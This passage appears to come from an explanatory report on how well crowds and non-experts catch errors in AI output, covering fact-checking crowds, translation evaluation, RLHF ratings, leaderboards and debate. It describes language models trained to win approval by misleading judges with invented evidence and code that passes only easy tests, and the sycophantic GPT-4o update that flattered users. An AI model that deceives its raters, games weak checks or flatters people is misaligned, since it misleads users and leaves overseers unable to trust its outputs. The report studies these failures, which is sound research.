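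Some of that increase arises because a summary covers a whole discussion. If each comment has a 3.9% chance of reporting a source check, six comments have a 21% chance of including at least one. By the same arithmetic, nearly every summary should mention a visible or audible detail, but only 69% did. So the summaries do seem to favour source checks over such details.

It is harder to show that the source checks made the community more accurate, because 774 of the 821 summaries came from posts where the person asking did not know the answer, so there was nothing to score the verdict against. On the challenge posts, the rules forbid giving away the answer, and many members probably regard looking it up as cheating, so the 72.3% mostly measures how well the forum does by looking and arguing. The forum could well do better when members are free to search, but it could also do worse, because a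 confident but mistaken claim to have found the source can sway a discussion as easily as a correct one.

### Crowds that check claims

Crowds have a longer record of judging whether claims are true, which is a form of error detection. *Scaling up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while more than a thousand Mechanical Turk workers saw only headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small groups of workers, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

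This is encouraging about cost, since paying a couple of dozen workers to read a headline is much cheaper than paying a professional for an afternoon. But the professionals agreed with one another only moderately, so matching them was not very hard. Most of the articles also came from human publishers. An implausible headline is a useful warning sign when the people who invent stories are careless or want attention, but a language model can make a false claim sound as dull as a true one.

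Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add corrections to posts, adds two things. Contributors write a note, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate whether it is helpful. The system then looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. In the basic version of its published method, the predicted rating that person *u* gives to note *n* is

*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

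Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generously this person usually rates. The two *f* terms place the person and the note on a scale that the software works out from past ratings, which often resembles the political left-right divide. When a note pleases only one side, the product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ accounts for its good ratings. The term *i*ₙ is high only if people on both sides rate the note well, and X displays the note if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4.

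This calculation doesn't require anyone to know whether the note is correct. It deals with errors that members of one political camp share by not counting their agreement as many separate votes, but it doesn't address mistakes that both camps make. Most people's ideas about what a fake face looks like have little to do with politics, so balancing a crowd politically would probably not have helped with StyleGAN faces. An equivalent rule for those faces would need to separate people by the cues they rely on.

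Agreement across viewpoints is also hard to get. If 90% of one camp and 30% of an equally large camp find a correct note helpful, the note will probably stay hidden despite its 60% majority. An analysis of X's public data up to March 2025 by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that more than 90% of notes never appeared. This is not a miss rate, since many of those notes were presumably wrong, redundant or pointless. But with so many notes hidden, the absence of one is very weak evidence that a post is accurate.

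Notes also tend to arrive late. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by roughly 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most people who were going to share it had already done so. A crowd that checks machine answers after publication often has to work quickly, while one that checks a batch before anyone uses it can take longer.

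### Why outside evidence keeps its value

A note with a link and a reverse image search both rely on evidence that the item's maker did not produce. This matters as quality rises, because a better generator changes the item but not that evidence.

Suppose that half of the pictures someone sees are AI-made, that 60% of the AI pictures contain an odd-looking detail, and that 10% of real photographs do too. Spotting an oddity then raises the probability that the picture is AI-made from 50% to 86%. If a new generator brings the 60% down to 12%, spotting an oddity raises the probability to only 55%, even though the viewer is as observant as before.

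Suppose that an image search finds a copy from before image generators existed for 40% of the real photographs, and wrongly reports one for 1% of the AI pictures. Finding such a copy raises the probability that the picture is real from 50% to almost 98%. These figures depend on how much the archives hold and how often the search makes mistakes, so they stay the same when the new generator produces better skin texture. Similarly, a reader can catch a misquoted number by checking the official table, however smooth the answer's prose is.

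Searching is much better at clearing real items than at exposing fakes. In this example, finding no earlier copy raises the probability that the picture is AI-made only from 50% to 62%, since most real photographs have no earlier copy either. On r/RealOrAI, commenters who had checked the source concluded "AI" 32% of the time, compared with 53% for all commenters who gave reasons. Because that community wrongly flags many real items, more searching might help most by reducing false alarms.

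Sometimes evidence from outside the text exposes a fake. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of the reviews, and in 35% of those for books about generative AI. Many used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing. But for a few books, several reviewers separately gave specific evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, which would remain a clue even if the prose were flawless. Nobody knows who or what wrote the books, so Dibia could not say how often the reviewers were right. Their suspicions also did little to the books' ratings. Half of the critical reviews of the most heavily suspected book mentioned AI, yet its average rating was 4.1 stars out of five.

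Outside evidence can lose its value too, but for other reasons. Someone can invent an author's biography, build a website to back up a false claim, or post a fake picture with an early date on it. Technology companies have tried to make a file's origin easier to check by attaching signed records or invisible marks, but social networks often strip the records when people upload a picture. Elmas also cites tests in which attackers who knew how the invisible marks worked could remove or forge them more than 80% of the time. Evidence is worth more when it is harder to fake, so an old newspaper archive that several libraries hold is better evidence than a profile page that anyone could have written last week, even if both turn up in the same search.

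## Can non-experts spot outputs that are wrong?

A reader can check a number against an official table, but first they need a reason to doubt it. People in deepfake experiments know to expect fakes, but someone reading a machine's answer to a medical or legal question is usually trying to learn something. If the answer is well written, no sentence stands out as needing a check.

### Why fluent writing hides errors

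Suppose a medicine leaflet says to take no more than four tablets a day, and a machine translates it into English. Errors in the translation could be very easy or very hard to notice.

| Faulty translation | What a reader needs to notice the fault |
|---|---|
| "Take no more than four tablet in day" | Ordinary English |
| "Take no more than four tablets a day" and, further down, "take two every four hours" | Memory of the earlier line and some arithmetic |
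| "Take no more than 400 tablets a day" | Common sense |
| "Take no more than eight tablets a day" | The original leaflet, or knowledge of the drug |

The bad grammar is the easiest fault to see, but it does no harm. Eight tablets could be dangerous, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone that the number is wrong.

Clumsy writing can also be a sign of errors. If a translation program garbles the sentences it gets wrong, a reader who has never seen the original can guess which ones are unreliable. When every sentence reads equally well, the reader loses that clue and has to either check every sentence or trust them all.

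Checking every answer is expensive, and the cost per error found goes up as quality rises. Suppose a careful check takes six minutes. If one answer in five contains a serious error, a checker finds one every half hour on average. If one in 50 does, finding one takes five hours on average. A worker paid by the answer loses money by being that careful, and may reasonably conclude after a morning without finding any errors that there are none.

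The errors that are harder to find also tend to be more severe. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark every error in machine and human translations from English to Russian and rate its severity from 1 to 5. Errors of meaning averaged 3.9, and errors of form, such as grammar and style, averaged 2.7. There were about twice as many errors of form, so a judge who noticed only those would still mark many errors and might think they had found them all.

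### What translation shows about rising quality

People have judged machine translations for many years as the translations kept improving. Translation also suits the study of error detection because each output can be checked against the original text. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has compared translation systems since 2006. Its judges first ranked translations and later scored each one. Single scores have become less useful for telling good systems apart, and judges now also mark individual errors.

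They mostly use two methods, which *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls the de facto gold standards. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), judges mark the faulty words and choose a type and a severity for each error, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), judges mark minor and major errors without sorting them into types, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100.

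Popov and colleagues tested how much these marks depend on who makes them. They took 497 passages that WMT had used in 2024, each with one human translation and translations by seven of the best systems. They compared WMT's own annotations with those of two new groups. The first was 13 professional translators who had passed a practical test and an interview. The second was in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a degree or any experience in translation.

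| Judges | Median time per translation | Errors marked per passage | Major errors marked | Share of the translators' errors they also marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 | 21% |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 | 52% |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 | – |

(The last column counts a passage as fully covered if the translators marked nothing in it, so both percentages are a little generous.)

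WMT's annotators marked about an eighth as many major errors as the translators did, so they missed serious errors as well as minor ones. The in-house evaluators did better. They marked almost as many major errors as the translators and fell behind mainly on minor ones. This suggests that a bilingual person without a translator's training can find many serious errors if they spend a few minutes on each passage.

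The in-house evaluators also saw all eight translations of a passage together and had extra examples of what counts as an error, which may explain some of their advantage over WMT's annotators. The translators used their own, more detailed marking scheme. The passages averaged about 35 words, so the translators marked an error for every seven or eight words of the original, even though some of the best systems available produced the translations. At that rate, they probably marked some matters of taste as well.

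Quick judgments were enough to show large differences. All three groups gave the lowest overall scores to the same system, Llama3-70B. But WMT's annotators could not reliably separate the other seven translations, while the translators' scores for all eight fell into seven distinguishable groups. The translators also rated the human translation first for fluency but only third for accuracy, so good writing can hide mistakes in human work too.

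Popov and colleagues later had in-house evaluators mark every passage twice more. Averaging three people's scores made the results steadier and brought the ranking slightly closer to the translators' ranking. But averaging discards much of the information in the three sets of marks. If each evaluator independently finds 52% of the errors, at least two of the three will find 53% of them, but at least one will find 89%. The actual gain would be smaller, because evaluators tend to miss the same difficult errors. A combined list would also include everyone's false alarms, and about a third of the in-house evaluators' marks matched none of the translators' marks. Still, a second person can check whether a marked phrase is wrong, which is much harder to do with a vote that doesn't point to a phrase.

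### The WMT results of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, judges often preferred machine translations to human ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs, such as English to Korean. The organisers had picked harder texts because systems had become so good. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still finished in the top group in 14 pairs. Human translations from professional agencies, supplied for 15 of the pairs, finished in the top group in only six.

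The human translations did much better when the judges were professionals.

| Judges | Language pairs with a human translation | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Linguists, researchers and students at Charles University | 3 | 0 |
| Bilingual workers with good records on Toloka, a site for paid online tasks | 6 | 1 |

If the choice of judges made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the professionals would happen by chance about once in 90 times. But the groups judged different languages, and the professionals judged Icelandic and Estonian, where machines were still clearly behind. That may explain part of the pattern. Professionals may also prefer the way their colleagues write, although they do not always favour human work, since they ranked the human translation well down the list for English to Chinese.

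The two Toloka workers who judged translations into Ukrainian spent 0.3 seconds per word of the original, about normal speed for reading one text, though they had two to compare. Measuring agreement between judges would not have exposed this as a problem, because Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the judges' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. The Arabic judges, for example, spent only 40 seconds per passage and agreed almost perfectly.

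A researcher with translation experience then rechecked the Serbian results and found made-up words that nobody had marked, as well as correct passages marked as errors. Serbian has two alphabets, and judges had marked every word of some translations as wrong because they were in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The researcher rejudged 40 documents and concluded that the first round had probably overrated two systems and may have underrated the human translation. Gemini still ranked above the human translation. Although the recheck was only one person's judgment, it showed that native speakers had missed made-up words, which are visible errors.

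Human translators did better in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026), by a team that entered the contest, recalculates the results from WMT's published data, in which judges marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems. In the 16 language pairs the team entered, human translation from scratch came first, although only six of those pairs included any human work. Machine drafts corrected by a person came eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did.

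The corrected drafts had fewer errors per passage than the translations written from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). The difference in major errors may be noise, because the judges did not see the same passages in both cases. It could also arise if people correcting a fluent draft fixed the awkward wording but missed some of the serious mistakes.

### How the question changes what judges find

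Clearer instructions can make judges find more errors. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) added a detailed tutorial and a description of each score range to the ESA method. With these additions, professional translators working from English to Japanese marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8, took about 11% longer and disagreed less about the scores.

The other change was to show several translations of a passage side by side. With three on the screen instead of one, the time per translation fell from 78 seconds to 54, and different translators' scores agreed better. But the translators marked 1.5 errors per passage instead of 1.9. They may have marked fewer false alarms, but they may also have compared the translations with one another instead of reading each one closely. WMT (2026) announced that it would use the side-by-side method that year. This makes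 sense for a contest, which needs a reliable ranking, but it is riskier for someone who wants to find every dangerous mistake, since judges can miss more errors even when their scores agree better.

A more specific question also helped lay judges with GPT-3. Crowd workers asked whether GPT-3 or a person wrote a text did no better than chance. Dou and colleagues instead asked trained crowd workers to mark faulty words and name the type of fault. The workers marked more than 41,000 stretches of text, enough to measure gaps between human writing and the output of models of several sizes. To mark a phrase as redundant or self-contradictory, a reader has to look at what the text says, while someone guessing who wrote it can rely on a general impression.

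Dou and colleagues built their list of error types from what laypeople noticed over several rounds of trials. This made the scheme easy for laypeople to use, but it measures only the errors they notice. If no worker questions a false date, it adds nothing to the error count. A falling count could therefore mean that a model makes fewer errors or that its errors have become harder for laypeople to see.

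### Why averages can hide errors on single items

In RLHF, judges often pick the better of two answers without marking any errors. MultiPref is a public collection of 10,461 such comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) focuses on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd workers and the experts picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. They disagreed on 23.6% when pairs that only one group called a tie are included.

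Yet when Jha ranked the six models by how often they won, the crowd's ranking and the experts' ranking were identical. The reason is that reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose experts compare models A and B 1,000 times and prefer A in 600 cases. A crowd reverses 50 of A's wins and 42 of B's. A now wins 592 times, which changes its win rate by less than one percentage point, although the crowd has reversed 92 of the experts' verdicts. In general, if the crowd switches a share *x* of the comparisons from A to B and a share *y* from B to A, then

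change in A's win rate = *y* − *x*

share of verdicts reversed = *x* + *y*

The two shares can both be large while the win rate barely changes, so a crowd leaderboard that matches the experts' is weak evidence that the crowd judges individual answers well. An average can also hide a rare but serious flaw. If one in 200 of A's answers contains a dangerous mistake that experts would always reject and the crowd never would, those answers would make the two groups' win rates for A differ by at most half a percentage point.

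Even the matching rankings were partly due to luck. Two of the six models were only 0.8 percentage points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places when the judges changed. With ten models spread over the same range of scores, the chance that at least one would change position rises to 86%, and with 20 a change is nearly certain. Jha also expects the reversals to matter when developers train models on such choices, because training uses each verdict separately, but did not test this.

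### Experts disagree too

The two experts who judged the same pair of answers in MultiPref disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. With that much disagreement, some reversals will happen even if experts and crowd workers have identical judgment, so the 9.2% is not the crowd's error rate. Suppose everyone, expert or not, has an 80% chance of preferring the same one of two answers, and there are no ties. Two experts will both choose that answer 64% of the time and both choose the other 4% of the time, as will two crowd workers. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowd workers do too, the two groups will choose opposite answers about 11% of the time.

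The MultiPref figure is slightly lower than that. So it shows how much a single verdict depends on who gives it, but it can't show by itself that experts notice things the crowd misses. That would require knowing how often two experts contradict two other experts, and MultiPref has only two experts for each pair.

Experts also disagree when they have plenty of time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with advanced degrees, mostly in computer science, to rank AI-written reports that answered research questions in that field. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two reports at random, with no ties. Agreement was 68% to 84% in the other projects the paper lists.

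Part of the trouble is that judges asked "which is better?" must each decide what matters, and one expert may want a complete answer while another wants a short one. Hwang and colleagues therefore also gave their experts narrower tasks. In one, they picked five to eight central claims in a report and checked whether the cited sources supported them. Hwang and colleagues conclude that experts must be asked explicitly about any particular aspect of quality they are meant to judge, and that the depth of their knowledge affects their answers.

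Agreement also varies a lot between narrow questions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares three experts' ratings with those of crowd workers on 21 questions about 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. They agreed well on whether the helper had given practical advice (0.77) or asked about the other person's experiences (0.76), but much less on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29).

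The crowd workers were less reliable, and clear questions did not reliably help. How well experts agreed with one another on a question only weakly predicted how well the crowd agreed with the experts (the correlation was 0.17). One reason may be that crowd workers often skip long instructions. Kumar and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people who don't write highly empathic messages may not recognise them. In earlier research, most people who had to write a comforting message produced a moderately empathic one by experts' standards.

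A crowd that disagrees with an expert's label is therefore not always wrong. How much this helps the crowd's case depends on the type of fault. If three experts disagree about whether a reply is warm enough, there may be no fact that would settle it. But if one expert points out that a translation has eight tablets where the original leaflet has four, the others can check the leaflet and should then agree. When an error can be demonstrated, expert disagreement often just means that some of the experts missed it.

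### Which errors do lay judges catch?

Non-experts are fairly good at spotting errors that contradict something most people know, as with the tweets about vaccines and the flat Earth or the invented biology that the Polish students read.

Non-experts can also find incoherent passages, repetition and contradictions in short texts, especially after training and with a list of things to look for. The made-up Serbian words show that they can miss even visible faults. More time and better instructions can help most with these faults, and the in-house evaluators' results suggest the same is true of many errors of meaning, as long as the judge has the original and can read it.

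Effort helps much less when the judge lacks the necessary knowledge. When WMT's organisers asked systems to translate into Maasai, an East African language, the systems often produced Swahili instead. A Maasai speaker would notice within a few words, but someone who reads neither language could study the page for an hour and find nothing wrong. Similarly, a reader would need the leaflet to spot a plausible but wrong dose, and would need to open a cited article to see that it doesn't support the claim. Omissions are especially hard to spot because there is no faulty word to mark, so the reader has to know what should have been there.

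Majority voting is a poor way to find these errors. Suppose one person in ten knows enough about a drug to recognise a wrong dose, and everyone else accepts it. In a group of 11, the chance that at least one person knows is 69%, but the chance that most of them do is about three in 10,000. The group will almost always accept the answer, even though someone in it could usually have explained what was wrong. Written reasons would share that person's knowledge with the others. Some developers hope that AI-written critiques can provide this knowledge when nobody in the group has it.

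## What happens when systems are trained to win people's approval?

In most of the experiments so far, people's judgments did not affect what the system produced. A face generator, for example, kept producing the same kind of faces whether or not people recognised them as fake. In RLHF, people's judgments shape the next version of the system, so a mistake that many raters share can change what it produces.

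### How training exploits shared errors

Developers use a reward model to predict people's ratings, and they train another model, called the policy, to score well on it. Being right improves an answer's rating only if raters can tell that it is right.

Suppose a model can write in a plain style or a polished one, and one answer in five is wrong in either style. Raters like correct answers equally in both styles, but they miss more mistakes in the polished one.

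| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers that raters approve | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 40% | 70% |
| All answers that raters approve | 80% | 86% |
| Approved wrong answers per 1,000 | 80 | 140 |

Training favours the polished style because polished answers win more approval, even though they are no more accurate. They could be wrong half the time and still match the plain style's 80% approval.

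A gap of six points can be enough for an almost complete switch. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a weight β. If the reward model scores each style by its approval rate, the best policy under that penalty has

new odds of polished = old odds × *e*^((0.86 − 0.80)/β)

With β = 0.02, the odds grow about twentyfold, so a model that started out using each style half the time would end up using the polished one in 95% of its answers.

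More raters make this outcome more certain. With 100 ratings of each style, the polished style comes out ahead about 85% of the time. With 1,000 ratings of each, it almost always does, because the extra ratings average out random noise but not the raters' shared preference.

Majority voting can strengthen the incentive if a flaw fools most raters, or remove it if the flaw fools only a minority. If a large crowd votes on every answer, and all wrong answers in a style are equally convincing, the crowd rejects the plain mistakes, which fool 40% of raters, and approves the polished ones, which fool 70%. Approval is then 80% for plain answers and 100% for polished ones, so the gap grows from 6 points to 20. If polished mistakes fooled only 45% of raters, the crowd would reject both kinds and there would be no gap.

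Raters do seem to share preferences of this kind. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring each quality separately helped AI judges notice factual errors, but did not significantly help crowd workers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a small fact-check of conversations that users had rated. Nine of the 12 responses with factual claims contained at least one error, and two users had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

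A reward model may not need many such ratings to learn the preference. *From Lists to Emojis* found that a reward model became significantly biased towards a format even when biased examples made up less than 1% of the data.

### An early experiment and a failed replication

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real judges. In one task, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story, which was typically several thousand words long. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own test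 cases.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on this task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they imitated their judges, who tried two or three simple tests. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

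Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Majority of five judges, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41% → 65% | 33% → 77% |
| Questions, reward from public votes | 9.4 points | 47% → 70% | 44% → 84% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 30% → 48% | 16% → 46% |

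(Each judge worked alone in the experiment. The last column is a calculation of how often a majority of five would approve a wrong answer, if all wrong answers were equally convincing.)

On the questions, training raised people's approval of wrong answers from below half to well above half. A larger crowd would have helped before training but done harm afterwards.

The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not simply making less effort. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors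 that judges looked for first. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set.

The question-answering results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model never received the story. The policy could hardly learn to be right, and in their rerun it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the version whose reward came from public votes.

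*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team says that many companies cut long texts in training, and that it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That defence would be stronger if the original paper had mentioned either choice.

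The critics seem right on the main point. The experiment on questions can't show what ordinary RLHF does to accuracy, because training puts much less pressure on a model to bluff when it can learn to be right. Still, the experiment illustrates what may happen on tasks where the model can't be right but can sound right, and people badly need to notice errors on those tasks.

Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human judging, so it's unclear how convincing their model's remaining mistakes would be. Suppose wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, as in their rerun, while the share of wrong answers that people approve rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original. Out of every 100 answers, the number that were both wrong and approved would fall only from about 24 to 20.

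The programming result has held up better so far. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Still, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general risk and point out that companies have already run into it when training on feedback from users instead of paid raters.

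### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of why a GPT‑4o update made the model more sycophantic. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because the update also changed how the model used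 memory and newer data, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-based reward contributed.

The checks before release failed. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval.

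A bigger A/B test would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. The raters were the people the model was flattering, and a reply that agrees with you can look sensible on its own. The fault is easier to see across many conversations, when the same model tells everyone that their plan is excellent. User feedback helped convince OpenAI of the problem within two days of the full release, although users' approval in the test had not revealed it.

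### What voters reward on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. A high rank is good publicity, and the rankings have become a business that investors valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

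In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the LMArena leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users who tried the public release missed the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Neowin reported that the unmodified version later ranked below rivals that were months old. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top.

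This suggests that a company can gain many places by changing a model's conversational style. It doesn't prove that the tuned version made more mistakes, since the votes don't record mistakes.

Companies could test several versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena replied that picking the luckiest of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. On the usual scale, an 11-point lead gives a model a 52% chance of winning a match instead of 50%.

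Arena's reply is convincing about luck, but luck is the only advantage that fresh votes remove. If one of the 27 versions scores higher because voters really prefer its cheerful tone, a million more votes will confirm its lead. Arena's operators don't regard this as a problem. The Decoder reported that they called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. That is a fair position for a site that measures what people like, but it doesn't justify reading the ranking as a measure of accuracy.

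The site has tried to correct for style. Its ranking rests on a formula in which each model has a strength *s*, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths. The correction adds the difference in style, *d*, with a weight *w* that the software estimates from the votes:

ln(odds that A beats B) = *s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ + *wd*

In *Does style matter?* (2024), by Arena's founding group, LMSYS, length had by far the largest weight of the style features, about eight times that of lists. After the correction for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in rank and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later added emoji and tone to the correction, after finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The experimental Llama 4 then dropped in rank too.

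Corrections like these come after someone has noticed what voters are rewarding. They are also limited to what software can measure, and counting emoji or bold phrases would not detect a made-up statistic.

Corrections for style may also remove real quality, since a longer answer can be more complete. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. Answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often, even after the researchers allowed for length and for which model wrote them. A full correction for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but it did not bring the ranking demonstrably closer to scores on tests of ability. The correlation with one broad index was 0.72 without correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction.

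To separate bias from quality, researchers would have to vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same. The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in longer conversations, perhaps because users in them read more closely. *compar:IA* (2026), the site's own description of its data, acknowledges that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

### How far other evidence and checks can help

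Defenders of voting can point to that correlation of 0.72. Over a wide range of models, people tend to prefer the more capable ones. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, looked at votes on mathematics questions where, according to two AI judges, one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right answer 74% of the time, and some of the other 26% were probably ties. Training on such votes would usually push a model towards correct answers.

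Jung and colleagues found that voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts and taxes. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, so something other than correctness decided many votes. Training also uses individual verdicts, and the comparison of lay and expert labels showed that many of these can be wrong even when the ranking of models looks right.

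Developers also don't rely on ratings alone. OpenAI says it combines reward signals for correctness, safety and helpfulness with whether users like an answer, and it has promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. IT之家 reports that Arena now ranks models on whether they take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Such checks can catch flaws that most users would miss or even enjoy. But someone has to think of a flaw before testing for it, as the missing test for sycophancy showed, and someone has to decide what to do when experts and users disagree. If developers train a model on a check, the model may learn to pass it without losing the flaw, so they need another check that they have kept out of training.

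A third approach is to reward answers that a computer can verify, such as the solution to an equation or a program that passes its tests. This takes the raters' preferences out of the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of the models trained on flawed rewards.

But the check has to be thorough. Their programming experiment also used an automatic reward, and training on only the two easiest tests still produced faulty programs that fooled people more often. Much of what people ask for also has no correct answer to check against. In the conversations used in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, most requests were for recommendations, emotional support or views on general questions such as politics and morals. Even when a computer can verify a final answer, it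 may not be able to verify the accompanying explanation. Developers still need someone to judge the explanation, and that person may need help finding its flaws, for example from a second AI system that argues against the first.

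## Can debate or AI critiques help non-experts judge stronger systems?

A second AI system may find flaws that no human judge would notice alone, so the judge only has to check the flaws it points out. But the second system can also be wrong, or make whatever argument is most persuasive, so the judge still has to tell real flaws from invented ones.

### How debate is meant to work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors.

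Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could never list everything that bears on the choice, but if both sides pick their most damaging objections, the judge can follow a single line of argument down to something easy to check, such as how long a passport takes.

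Counting prime numbers shows how much work debate can save a judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and Bob disagrees. Alice must say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks one he disputes. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about 20 splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. A competent opponent can therefore expose a false total, and the judge only has to add up some figures and test one number.

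Irving and colleagues put this in general terms by imagining a fast, reliable checking procedure, *H*, as the judge. Alone, *H* can only answer a question *q* directly. With one adviser, it can accept any answer for which some argument *x* passes the check. With an opponent as well, the argument must survive every possible reply *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Here ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". Further turns add more of these symbols and let the same *H* judge harder questions. With enough turns and perfect play, *H* can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that would take a computer an impractically long time to solve directly.

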